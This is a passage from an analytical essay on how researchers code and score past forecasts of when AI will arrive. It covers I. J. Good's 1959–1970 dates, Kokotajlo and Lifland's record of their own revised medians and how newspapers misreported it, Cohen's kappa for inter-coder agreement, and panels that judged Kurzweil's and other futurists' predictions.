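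Brooks gave no probabilities, so, as with Vinge, we can't tell how surprised he would be if his dates were wrong. A forecast with only a "no earlier than" (NET) date can never turn out too optimistic, however late the event is. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, and he called the prediction "solid" and "probably wildly optimistic" in consecutive sentences. Only two of the 14 predictions in his AI and robotics table have both a NET date and a latest (BY) date. One is the "next big thing", which he judged to have arrived in 2023 with large language models. The other is dexterous robot hands, for which he gave NET 2030 and BY 2040, with "(I hope!)" written beside the later date.

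## Good, 1959 to 1970: a conditional forecast and three revisions

Brooks gave firm dates but no probabilities. About sixty years earlier, I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, had put rough odds on his forecasts. He dated the arrival of powerful AI four times between 1959 and 1970. His first date applies only if someone builds the machine, so a coder has to decide how to treat the chance that nobody does. Because Good gave four dates, the coder also has to decide how many rows one person should get.

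### Four statements, three milestones

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that developing "a really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". This guess was conditional on it happening within the next 100 years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He gave the paper as a lecture at an IBM laboratory on 17 December 1958, and IBM issued it as a report the following June.

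In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it and ask it to design a better machine, and an "explosive development in science" would follow. He guessed 1978 for "when all this will come to pass".

In 1965 Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser quotes the date in Good's 1970 paper, *Some future social repercussions of computers*, as "c. 1994 ± 10", but the published abstract has only "within a few decades".

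The table gives the years for each statement's own milestone, ignoring any conditions for now.

| Statement | Milestone | Armstrong's single year | minPY | maxIY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 1979 | 1979 |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 (end-date) or 1982 (midpoint) | 2000 | none |
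| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 1994 | 1994 |

Good thought these three milestones lay close together. In 1959 he thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the "critical size" at which machines start designing better machines. In 1965 he thought it "fairly probable" that a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent at double the cost. Recording all four forecasts as human-level AI therefore adds only a small error in Good's view, though someone who expects a long gap between human-level and superhuman machines would disagree.

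In the 1962 statement, "all this" refers to more than the explosion in science. Before giving the date, Good had also described mass unemployment, overpopulation caused by the end of disease, and an American and a Russian machine that decide to merge. It would be unreasonable to require the merger before counting the forecast as fulfilled, so the explosion in science is the sensible milestone.

The 1965 paper has several possible dates. Good based it on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, and one online bibliography lists it as Good (1966). The forecast year is 2000 whichever date the coder picks, because the time phrase refers to a century, but the wait varies from 34 to 38 years.

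### From a conditional date to an overall one

The 1959 sentence contains two separate beliefs, one about whether the artificial brain will arrive and one about when. Let p be Good's probability that someone builds it within the 100 years. Let G(t) be the probability that it exists by year t, assuming that someone does build it in that period. His overall probability, written F(t) as before, is then

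F(t) = p × G(t),

and his overall median date is the year in which p × G(t) reaches one half. If his 20 years marks the middle of G, then G is one half in 1979. With p at 0.6, his overall probability for 1979 is only 30%, so his median date must be later.

To find out how much later, the coder needs a shape for G. "Multiplied or divided by" suggests a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If 1.5 is one standard deviation, about two thirds of G lies between 13 and 30 years, or from 1972 to 1989. For p = 0.6 the calculation runs:

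- G(t) has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.6, which is 0.833.
- A bell curve reaches 0.833 at 0.97 standard deviations above its middle.
- Each standard deviation multiplies the wait by 1.5, so the wait is 20 × 1.5^0.97, or about 30 years.

| Chance that anyone builds it (p) | Value G has to reach | Overall median wait | Overall median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 years | 1979 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 21 years | 1980 |
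| 0.75 | 0.67 | 24 years | 1983 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 30 years | 1989 |
| 0.55 | 0.91 | 34 years | 1993 |
| 0.51 | 0.98 | 46 years | 2005 |

The condition hardly matters if Good was nearly sure of success, but it moves the date by decades if he thought success barely more likely than not. "Odds on" is consistent with every row of the table except the first. If p were below one half, there would be no median date within the century.

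Good supplied the 20 years, the factor of 1.5, the century and "odds on", but the coder has to supply the rest, including guesses at the value of p and the meaning of the 1.5. With p at 0.6, the median wait falls from 30 years to about 25 if Good meant his range to hold 90% of the probability, and rises to about 36 if he meant it to hold half. If he meant 20 years as the most likely wait, the median of the same curve is about 24 years even before the coder applies p.

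The AI Impacts columns need fewer assumptions, but they leave a range of 80 years. The only outcome Good called more likely than not, without conditions, was arrival within 100 years, so minPY is 2059. His overall probability of arrival by 1979 was below one half unless he was certain of arrival within the 100 years, so maxIY is 1979. A coder who ignores the condition enters 1979 in both columns.

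It is better to enter 1979 as a conditional date, with "odds on" in the field for conditions, than to enter 1989 or 2005, which Good did not name. The conditional date is also the part that the outcome can test. If an artificial brain first arrived in 2020, his estimate of 20 years would be too short by a factor of three. If none arrived by 2059, the condition would fail, and only his "odds on" would look wrong.

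The 1962 date seems to be conditional too. Right after giving it, Good wrote that his expectations might be wrong and that machines might have an intelligence "ceiling", leaving them useful for retrieving information but uninspired at everything else. He again thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. The same correction should move his overall median past 1978, but nobody can calculate how far. He gave a range for the cost, about $500 million give or take a factor of ten, but not for the year.

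A coder who relied on Muehlhauser's quotations would not see this second condition, because the 1962 extract ends with the cost. The 1959 extract omits the preceding sentence, which shows what Good was discussing, and this omission also affects the date.

### Twenty years from when?

In the missing sentence, Good asked how much people should spend on developing artificial brains. So his guess about "the time it will take to develop" one could be the length of a project that might start in 1959 or much later. By his own figures, work on the necessary scale had not begun. He imagined that a machine good enough to design its successor would cost about $100 million, and he noted that Frank Rosenblatt, inventor of the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, had attracted a grant of $100,000.

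The 100-year condition also makes more sense if the 20 years start when serious work on the project does, because the century then leaves room for a late start. Suppose instead that the 20 years ran from 1959 and p was 0.6. On the curve above, if no artificial brain existed by 2005, Good would have given one only a 3% chance of arriving in the remaining 54 years, so he would have had little reason to mention a century.

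On the other hand, his next guess was 1978, exactly 20 years after the lecture. He also supported the 1959 guess by saying how fast and cheap electronic components would be "in ten years time", an argument that depends on the calendar date. The 1978 date is the strongest evidence on either side because Good chose the year himself, so it is reasonable to count from the lecture. The coder should still record the doubt, since on the project reading the 1959 statement gives a duration and no forecast year.

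### When Good changed his mind

The first of the three apparent revisions to the original forecast, from 1979 to 1978, exists only if the coder counts from the printed report. If the coder counts from the lecture, the two dates are the same. The estimated cost rose between the two papers, from about $100 million to about $500 million.

The well-known 1965 sentence doesn't prove that Good changed his view either, because he could have written it while still expecting the machine in 1978. On the curve above, G reaches 0.96 by 2000, so anyone who held the 1959 view with a p above 0.52 would also have thought arrival by 2000 more likely than not.

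Another passage in the 1965 paper suggests that he no longer did. Good expected people and machines working closely together to produce the best intellectual feats until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. He thought the feats they achieved "by say 1980" would encourage large grants for further development, which makes sense only if he expected the machine not to exist by then. A coder who reads the whole paper can therefore record a maxIY of about 1980 alongside the minPY of 2000. Twenty years of well-funded work from 1980 would also end in 2000, which gives some support to the project reading.

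The 1994 date falls within that range of 1980 to 2000. Muehlhauser writes that by 1970 Good had pushed his timelines back, and the passage about grants suggests he had already done so by May 1964, when he finished amending the paper. Good seems to have held two opinions and stated each twice: one in 1959 and 1962 that put the machine near 1978, and one in 1965 and 1970 that put it between 1980 and 2000.

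The size of the change is uncertain because the early dates are conditional and "c. 1994" may not be. With p at 0.55, the overall median for the 1959 statement is 1993, almost the same as the later date. That is probably a coincidence, but a coder who subtracts 1978 from 1994 and reports a 16-year delay assumes that the two dates are either both conditional or both unconditional.

The 1970 paper may contain more evidence on this point. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, 2012) quotes Good as arguing that the machine deserved attention even if the chance of its being available "[soon]" was small. The brackets show that an editor substituted "soon" for Good's own words. If those words named a year, a coder could learn more about his probabilities from them than from "± 10".

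### One speaker, one to four rows

Comparing people in a dataset requires deciding how many times to count each person. The table applies some common rules to Good, using the end-date reading for 1965.

| Rule | Rows | Forecast years | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every statement | 4 | 1979, 1978, 2000, 1994 | 24 years |
| Keep the first | 1 | 1979 | 20 years |
| Keep the last | 1 | 1994 | 24 years |
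| Average them | 1 | 1988, as if stated in 1964 | 24 years |
| Keep the first in each decade | 3 | 1979, 1978, 1994 | 20 years |
| Remove repeats less than ten years apart, starting from the first | 2 | 1979, 1994 | 22 years |

Good's average wait barely changes with the choice of rule, which mainly affects how much influence he has and which of his opinions are kept. Keeping only his first or only his last statement loses the other opinion. Which statement counts as last also depends on how far the search went, since a newer find would replace it. Averaging produces a forecast year he never named, which Armstrong's final rule forbids, and a statement date on which he made no statement. The decade rule keeps the 1959 and 1962 statements, which express the same opinion, and drops the 1965 statement, where his new opinion first appears.

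The last rule in the table is one version of what AI Impacts did. It works well here by luck, because the only two of Good's four statements that are at least ten years apart, those of 1959 and 1970, express different opinions. As with Minsky, the rule doesn't specify which statements to keep. If the coder compares each statement with the one immediately before it, they drop those of 1962, 1965 and 1970 and keep only that of 1959. A coder who starts from the best-known statement, that of 1965, keeps only that one, because the other three all fall within ten years of it.

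Later lists often use Good's 1965 forecast. *Timeline of AI timelines*, for example, has no entries between Turing's in 1950 and two from 1965, one of which is Good's, with a predicted year of 2000. This makes him look less optimistic than he was in 1959, because the 1965 forecast was for 35 years ahead instead of 20.

This could matter for AI Impacts' finding that the six very early predictions were unusually optimistic. If one of the six is Good's 1959 statement, replacing it with his 1965 statement would leave five of the six below the median wait. The probability of getting a result at least that lopsided by chance would rise from 1.6% to 10.9%. The evidence for early optimism would then be weak, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

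The argument for dropping repeat forecasts is that people who forecast often would otherwise outweigh everyone else. If one of the five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists in the AI Impacts collection were Good's and a coder added his other three, he would account for half of the resulting eight rows. Several rows from one person can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Three of Good's four waits fall in the window of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala tested, and the fourth does too on the midpoint reading, so one man could supply four confirmations of the idea that AI is always about 20 years away. The imbalance would be larger for the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who have published a series of revised dates in recent years.

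Dropping repeats, however, removes the best evidence on whether forecasters keep moving their dates. If one person says 1979 and another later says 1994, they may simply disagree, but if the same person gives both dates, the coder can at least treat the speaker's temperament and vocabulary as roughly constant. Good's range of waits was 13 to 30 years in 1959 and 14 to 34 years in 1970, so eleven years later he thought the machine was slightly further away.

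A researcher can meet both concerns by keeping all four rows, labelling them with the same speaker, and choosing how to use them when the analysis begins. The researcher would use every row to study revisions, but could give each of Good's rows a weight of one quarter when comparing speakers, so that he counts as one person without an invented average date. Weighting also avoids the ten-year cutoff, for which AI Impacts gave no reason. The time between two statements is a poor guide to whether the second is new. Good appears to have changed his mind within two years of naming 1978, while McCarthy was still repeating "5 to 500 years" after three decades.

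## Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2018 to 2026: forecasters who coded their own statements

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked out how their own forecasts fit together, a task Good had left to others for his four dates. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Kokotajlo used to be a researcher at OpenAI. In January 2026 they published a year-by-year record of their median dates for AGI in the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They are best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

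In the record, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Few coders have had better material than Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had kept many of their old posts and could say what they had meant. They still had to make most of the choices that coders face with statements by Minsky or Good.

### Bare years, blanks and memory

Kokotajlo and Lifland coded a year given without further detail as its midpoint, so "2030" became 2030.5. This is sensible when nobody knows which part of the year the speaker meant, and the error is at most about six months. But the rule can introduce small shifts into a series of forecasts. In August 2025 Kokotajlo put his median at about the end of 2029, which they entered as 2030.0. In November he said "around 2030", which the rule turns into 2030.5, half a year later, though both phrases could easily describe the same date.

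Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote "unknown" where they found no figure. They assigned no year to Kokotajlo's view, held since about 2013, that AGI might plausibly arrive in his lifetime. They also left Lifland's AGI median for 2020 blank, although he had a recorded median of 2041 for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone. They were less strict with Kokotajlo's AGI column, which includes dates for several other milestones.

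Eleven of Kokotajlo's 15 dated entries come with a quotation, but only two of Lifland's nine do. For mid-2024 Lifland entered 2035 and added, "I forget why I updated". Some of the quotations are recollections. Kokotajlo's entry for August 2021 is 2029, based on his later remark that his median "was something like 2029" when he wrote a story that month. The same remark is quoted for his December 2022 entry of 2027, but in it he says only that his timelines had "shortened somewhat" since the story. The record is also inconsistent about when he joined OpenAI, giving early 2022 in one entry and late 2022 in the next.

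Armstrong and colleagues advise ignoring later clarifications. Applied strictly, this would remove all three of Kokotajlo's entries for 2021 and 2022. That seems too harsh, because in February 2025, well before anyone was arguing about his record, he wrote that his median had been 2027 "since 2022". Still, he and Lifland compiled the list to answer newspapers that had exaggerated their change of mind, so they had a reason to remember their forecasts as steady. A column marking which figures were recorded at the time and which come from memory would let readers allow for this.

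### Several milestones in one column

The table shows some of the entries in Kokotajlo's series, with the event that each statement concerned.

| Date of entry | What Kokotajlo dated | AGI median entered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Human-machine intelligence parity, 30% by 2040 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | "HLMI", machine intelligence at a human level, 40% by 2040 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | A "point of no return", 50% by 2030 | 2030 |
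| November 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs automatable | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | The intelligence explosion | 2028 |

The 2018 figure was an answer to a question that Anthony (2016) had posted on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* The criteria, as copied in Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, describe a two-hour exam taken by a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. A machine could do well in that exam and still be worse than top experts at many other things. By late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave parity before 2040 a 96% chance.

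If Kokotajlo was answering the question as written, his 30% was for an easier event than AGI, and his AGI median was later than any conversion of the 30% would give. According to the record, the exam might come before AGI, but he was interpreting the question at the time as something like AGI in the stronger sense, which no outside coder could have known.

The "point of no return" is harder to translate. A month before giving the 50% figure, Kokotajlo (2020) defined it in *The date of AI Takeover* as the day when people working to reduce AI risks lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He warned that this day might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI. Two of his three examples involve only weak or narrow AI, such as persuasion tools that ruin public debate. In the third, a superhuman AGI already exists and nobody knows how to align it. His AGI median could therefore have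 been later than 2030 or somewhat earlier.

One of the two largest movements in the series is from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, but the first date was converted from a probability for one milestone and the second is a direct median for another. Kokotajlo's remembered median of 2029 for August 2021 suggests that his opinion did move about that far, though the move may have taken a year longer than the graph shows.

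The remote-jobs entry is safer. An AI that could do the work of ordinary remote employees might still fall short of the best experts, so strictly speaking, 2027 is only the earliest his AGI median could be. But in January 2025 he wrote that he "still" had 2027 as his median year for AGI, which is consistent with the entry.

In his entry for April 2025, Lifland converted between milestones another way, adding a year to his 2030 median for a "superhuman coder" to get 2031 for AGI. Adding can give too early a date, because the median total of two consecutive waits is usually longer than the sum of their medians when both have long tails. If two independent stages each have a constant yearly chance of finishing and a median of 10 years, the median for both is about 24 years. Lifland gave an example in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, where he said that his medians for automated coding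 and AGI were three years apart, although his median for the time between the two events was about 1.25 years.

### From "30% by 2040" to a median date

The entries for 2018 and early 2020 required more inference. A statement of 30% by 2040 implies only that the median is later than 2040, so under AI Impacts' scheme it would have a maxIY of 2040 and no minPY. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the 30% "maybe means something like 2070 median?" and that the 40% might mean something like 2050.

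A constant yearly chance of arrival gives earlier dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a probability p of arriving within n years. If the yearly chance is h, then

(1 − h)ⁿ = 1 − p.

The median wait m is the number of years after which the chance of no arrival has fallen to one half, so (1 − h)ᵐ = ½. Combining the two gives

m = n × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − p).

- For 30% by 2040, said in 2018, n is 22 and m is 22 × 0.693 ÷ 0.357, or about 43 years. The median is 2061 and the yearly chance is 1.6%.
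- For 40% by 2040, said in 2020, n is 20 and m is 20 × 0.693 ÷ 0.511, or about 27 years. The median is 2047 and the yearly chance is 2.5%.

To get 2070 and 2050 instead, the yearly chance has to fall after 2040, from 1.6% to 1.1% for the first and from 2.5% to 1.8% for the second. Both are drops of roughly 30%, so the two guesses are more consistent than they look. A lognormal curve like the one used for Good fits both with the same spread. If one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by five, the medians come out at 2069 and 2050. That spread is extremely wide compared with Good's factor of 1.5, and it puts the middle two thirds of the 2018 forecast between about 2028 and the 2270s.

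A falling chance is reasonable, because if AGI has not arrived by 2040, the problem is probably harder than it seemed. Lifland also told AXRP that he expects growth in computing power and research labour to slow a lot in the 2030s, which lengthens the tail of his forecast.

However, a statement Lifland made in July 2022 points the other way. He gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. A coder who had only the 20% and assumed a constant yearly chance would have put Lifland's median at about 2065, fifteen years too late, because his two figures imply that the yearly chance roughly doubles after 2036. The shape assumed for the 2070 figure would have produced an even larger error. This is one man's opinion about a slightly different milestone, but it is a rare case where the conversion can be checked.

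| Shape of belief | 30% by 2040, said in 2018 | 40% by 2040, said in 2020 | Apparent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lognormal, with Lifland's spread of July 2022 | 2052 | 2045 | 7 years |
| The same number of percentage points every year | 2055 | 2045 | 10 years |
| Constant yearly chance | 2061 | 2047 | 14 years |
| The published record | 2070 | 2050 | 20 years |

Kokotajlo raised one probability from 30% to 40%. Depending on the curve used to infer his median, that change shifts it by 7 or 20 years. A researcher who wants to know how quickly he changed his mind would do better to compare the two probabilities and leave the medians blank.

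### The old mode and the new median

The record was a reply to press coverage. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back the date in *AI 2027*. The group complained that The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post had compared an old modal date with a new figure of a different kind.

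When the authors published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The new figure in most of the articles was the model's output with every input set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of the model's forecasts. The website also showed Lifland's inputs by default, and his dates were later than Kokotajlo's.

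The change is smaller when we compare only comparable forecasts. In the table's entry for early 2026, the most likely year is the one Lifland gave to AXRP.

| Comparison for Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely year with most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 or 2 years |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
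| Old most likely year with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3½ years |

The most likely year moved less than the median because a forecaster can shift probability from the next few years to much later ones without changing which year is most likely.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* supports much of the complaint. It correctly calls 2027 the "most likely year" in the original forecast, then reports a delay of "about" three years and a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence. Those two figures conflict, because the scenario put superintelligence in late 2027, about seven years before 2034. The article also puts autonomous coding in the 2030s, which matches Lifland's median of early 2032 but not Kokotajlo's of late 2029.

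The newspapers were right that the dates had moved later, though they overstated how far. The Independent attributed 2034 to the group's modelling, never calling it Kokotajlo's own view, and quoted him saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Astral Codex Ten's launch post from April 2025, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but people were always going to remember 2027 from a scenario with that year in its name. The group contacted the publications, and the only one that replied denied that its article contained a mistake.

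A later article made the error worse. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) wrote in October that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Voss treats a most likely year as a median, a model's date for superintelligence as Kokotajlo's own date for AGI, and a change of about two and a half years as a change of seven. A coder who trusted the word "median" would enter two wrong rows.

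### Later updates and a changed milestone

By October, Kokotajlo's dates had been moving earlier for months. The group's headline milestone is now the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's medians for this milestone earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again.

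| Median for the automated coder | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 |

The April update also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's at roughly mid-2029. Comparing his previous AGI median of December 2030 with the November 2027 date in the August column would suggest a move of three years earlier, but the like-for-like change for the automated coder was about two years.

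The April 2025 forecasts were for the superhuman coder, a harder milestone than the automated coder that replaced it. Lifland's median went from 2030 for the superhuman coder to 2032 for the automated coder, so the two-year gap understates how much his timeline had lengthened by the end of 2025.

The August forecasts are also explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the authors were assuming there would be none. Part of the latest movement may therefore come from the condition, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published medians.

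Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree more than their August medians suggest. The medians are a little over two years apart, but Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland doesn't reach 90% until October 2070.

In late November Kokotajlo dated another milestone, the full automation of AI research. He said it was "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and might come in 2028 or 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In his written introduction to the episode, Patel describes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence "next year". A coder working from the introduction would record a more advanced milestone for 2027 and miss the qualifier "slightly".

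## Do different judges code the same statement alike?

Kokotajlo and Lifland could consult their own memories, but most coders have only the words, which two careful people can read differently. Armstrong chose the years for his 95 statements by himself, so his column doesn't show which years a second reader would have changed. To test a coding rule, researchers have at least two people apply it separately and count how often they agree.

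### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 statements of the form "within N years" and decide whether each speaker meant a deadline or a range. Under Armstrong's rules, a deadline is recorded as the last year of the period and a range as the middle year.

| | Coder B: deadline | Coder B: range | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: deadline | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Coder A: range | 10 | 10 | 20 |
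| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 statements, which sounds good. But each of them answers "deadline" 80% of the time, so they would often agree even without reading the statements. By chance alone, both would say "deadline" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "range" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the coders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

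κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each coder had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

The coders in the table disagreed ten times in each direction, so their average forecast years could be almost identical even though they differ on a fifth of the rows. For "within thirty years", they differ by 15 years. Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, which suits labels but not years, since 2014 and 2015 are much closer than 2000 and 2015. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more.

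Kappa requires two coders who follow the same rule. Mouynes (2026) met that requirement in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*. She and a second researcher independently graded the same 135 yearly outlooks from banks and other institutions. Her article reports that 16% of the outlooks named the event that later moved markets, but it doesn't report how often the two graders agreed.

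For the AI statements, Armstrong invited readers in 2012 to choose their own years and compare them with his. AI Impacts recoded the data in 2015, but it recorded limits where he had recorded a best guess. The two codings may differ because they follow different rules, even if the coders read a statement the same way, so comparing them can't give a kappa for Armstrong's rules.

The dataset allows a small check on consistency because some people appear in it more than once. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* names five of them, including Kurzweil, Good and Brooks, who each have at least one row marked as relying on expert authority and at least one without that mark. These differences needn't be mistakes, since someone can appeal to his own authority in one place and give arguments in another. But it would be a mistake to use the column to sort people into experts and non-experts.

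### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes 2009 and 2019 in long lists of short statements. Because Kurzweil gave the year for each statement, judges only have to decide what it means and whether it came true. For *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Armstrong, 2013), volunteers rated 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

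Nine of the eighteen people who volunteered returned judgments. According to the companion post on the method, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, each volunteer got the statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early would still have judged a random sample. One person judged all 172 statements and another judged only ten. Together they made 531 judgments, or about three per statement. A separate group of about five people, recruited through a site called Youtopia, judged all but one of the statements and gave second opinions on 33.

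Armstrong's volunteers called 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The Youtopia group was much harsher, at 30% and 57%. Since both groups drew on nearly the same statements, the gap must come mainly from the judges or their instructions. Armstrong had told his own volunteers to judge the exact statement and ignore neighbouring ones, but he left this out of the Youtopia instructions. But with so few judges, one severe person could also account for much of the gap.

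The instruction about neighbours matters because Armstrong split related sentences into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One judge marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one hit out of two. A coder who kept the sentences together would probably have recorded a single miss.

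Splitting can also count against the forecaster. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, a coder who separates them records four misses instead of one. Kurzweil and Armstrong evidently split the material differently, because Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in one version of his reviews and 147 in another.

Kurzweil judged 102 of the 108 predictions correct (94%), and 127 of the 147 (86%). The 127 include 12 that were only "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. Without them, the score is 78%. But leniency about dates can't explain why he rated himself so much higher than the volunteers did, because Armstrong had told them to count anything that came true by 2011.

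Different readings of ordinary words may explain more of the disagreement. One commenter on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil called a thing "common" once it was on sale at any price, while the commenter used the word for things people wouldn't be surprised to see. Another suggested that the judges might not know how widely the latest technology had spread, or that Kurzweil might overestimate this. An agreement score can't show which commenter was right.

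Forecasters sometimes grade themselves more harshly than other judges do. The software engineer Dan Luu, who has regraded the predictions of many futurists, gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 on a strict reading and between 7 and 8 on a lenient one. Yegge thought readers discussing the review had been too generous, and gave himself a lower score than Luu had.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

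Armstrong repeated the exercise seven years later with many more judges. In *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* (Armstrong, 2020), he asked for volunteers to judge 105 statements on the same scale, again in random order. Thirty-four people returned answers, and 24 of them judged every statement.

| | Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | Youtopia, 2013 | Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
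| Statements | 172 | 171 | 105 |
| Judges | 9 | about 5 | 34 |
| Judgments | 531 | 204 | 3,078 |
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 65% |

Armstrong measured disagreement by numbering the answers from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false" and calculating the standard deviation for each statement. That figure would be 0 if all the judges gave the same answer and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". The average across statements was 0.97.

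That figure means little without a chance level to compare it with. About 12% of the answers were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false". If the judges had given answers in these proportions without reading the statements, the standard deviation would have been about 1.46. A rough equivalent of weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.97² ÷ 1.46², or about 0.56. The true value is somewhat lower, because an average of squares is larger than the square of an average. The judges agreed much more than they would have by chance, but a single judge's answer would still be an unreliable basis for a row.

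The judges unanimously called five statements false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread by 2019 that lacking a computer would rarely be a problem for a student. People could reasonably differ on how often counts as "rarely" and on whose problem it was.

Splitting the text caused trouble here too. Statement 85 began "The issue is complicated by", and a reader of Armstrong's request for volunteers asked what Kurzweil was talking about. Kurzweil had introduced the issue in an earlier statement, which a judge might see much later in the random order, or never.

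The score also depends on how the judgments are combined. Armstrong pooled all the answers and found that 12% were "true". Luu averaged the answers to each statement, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, and found that only three of the 105 statements, about 3%, were "true". He called the 12% figure meaningless as a measure of accuracy, partly because judges could skip statements.

Leaving out the four judges who skipped statements didn't change Armstrong's percentages to two significant figures, so skipping probably made little difference. Averaging also has a serious drawback, because if half the judges say "true" and half say "false", the average is "cannot decide", which nobody answered. With 34 judges, five who say "false" are enough to stop a statement from counting as "true", even if the other 29 are sure of it. The 12% describes how the judges voted and the 3% describes how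 often they nearly all voted "true", so neither is simply the share of Kurzweil's predictions that came true.

Luu also graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited to support the 86% figure. He found four of 59 correct, or seven of 62 if he included three borderline cases. The list differs from the ones Armstrong used, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 86% and 7% is far too large to be due to chance.

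### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Judges can also disagree about whether a passage contains a prediction at all. This problem was central to a study by the consultancy Arb Research, which looked for forecasts in the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky (2022), who commissioned the study, describes it in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' published non-fiction, and searched them for predictions by hand and with pattern-matching software. Contractors then helped score the hundreds of predictions Arb found.

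Each prediction got one of three verdicts: unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky's summary covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. He reports that Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

Luu objected that Karnofsky had left out everything in the "ambiguous or near miss" group. Luu agreed with leaving out statements too vague to judge, but argued that a near miss is still a miss. This seems right, so the group should have been split in two. If a writer has 40 hits, 40 clear misses and 20 near misses, leaving out the near misses raises his score from 40% to 50%.

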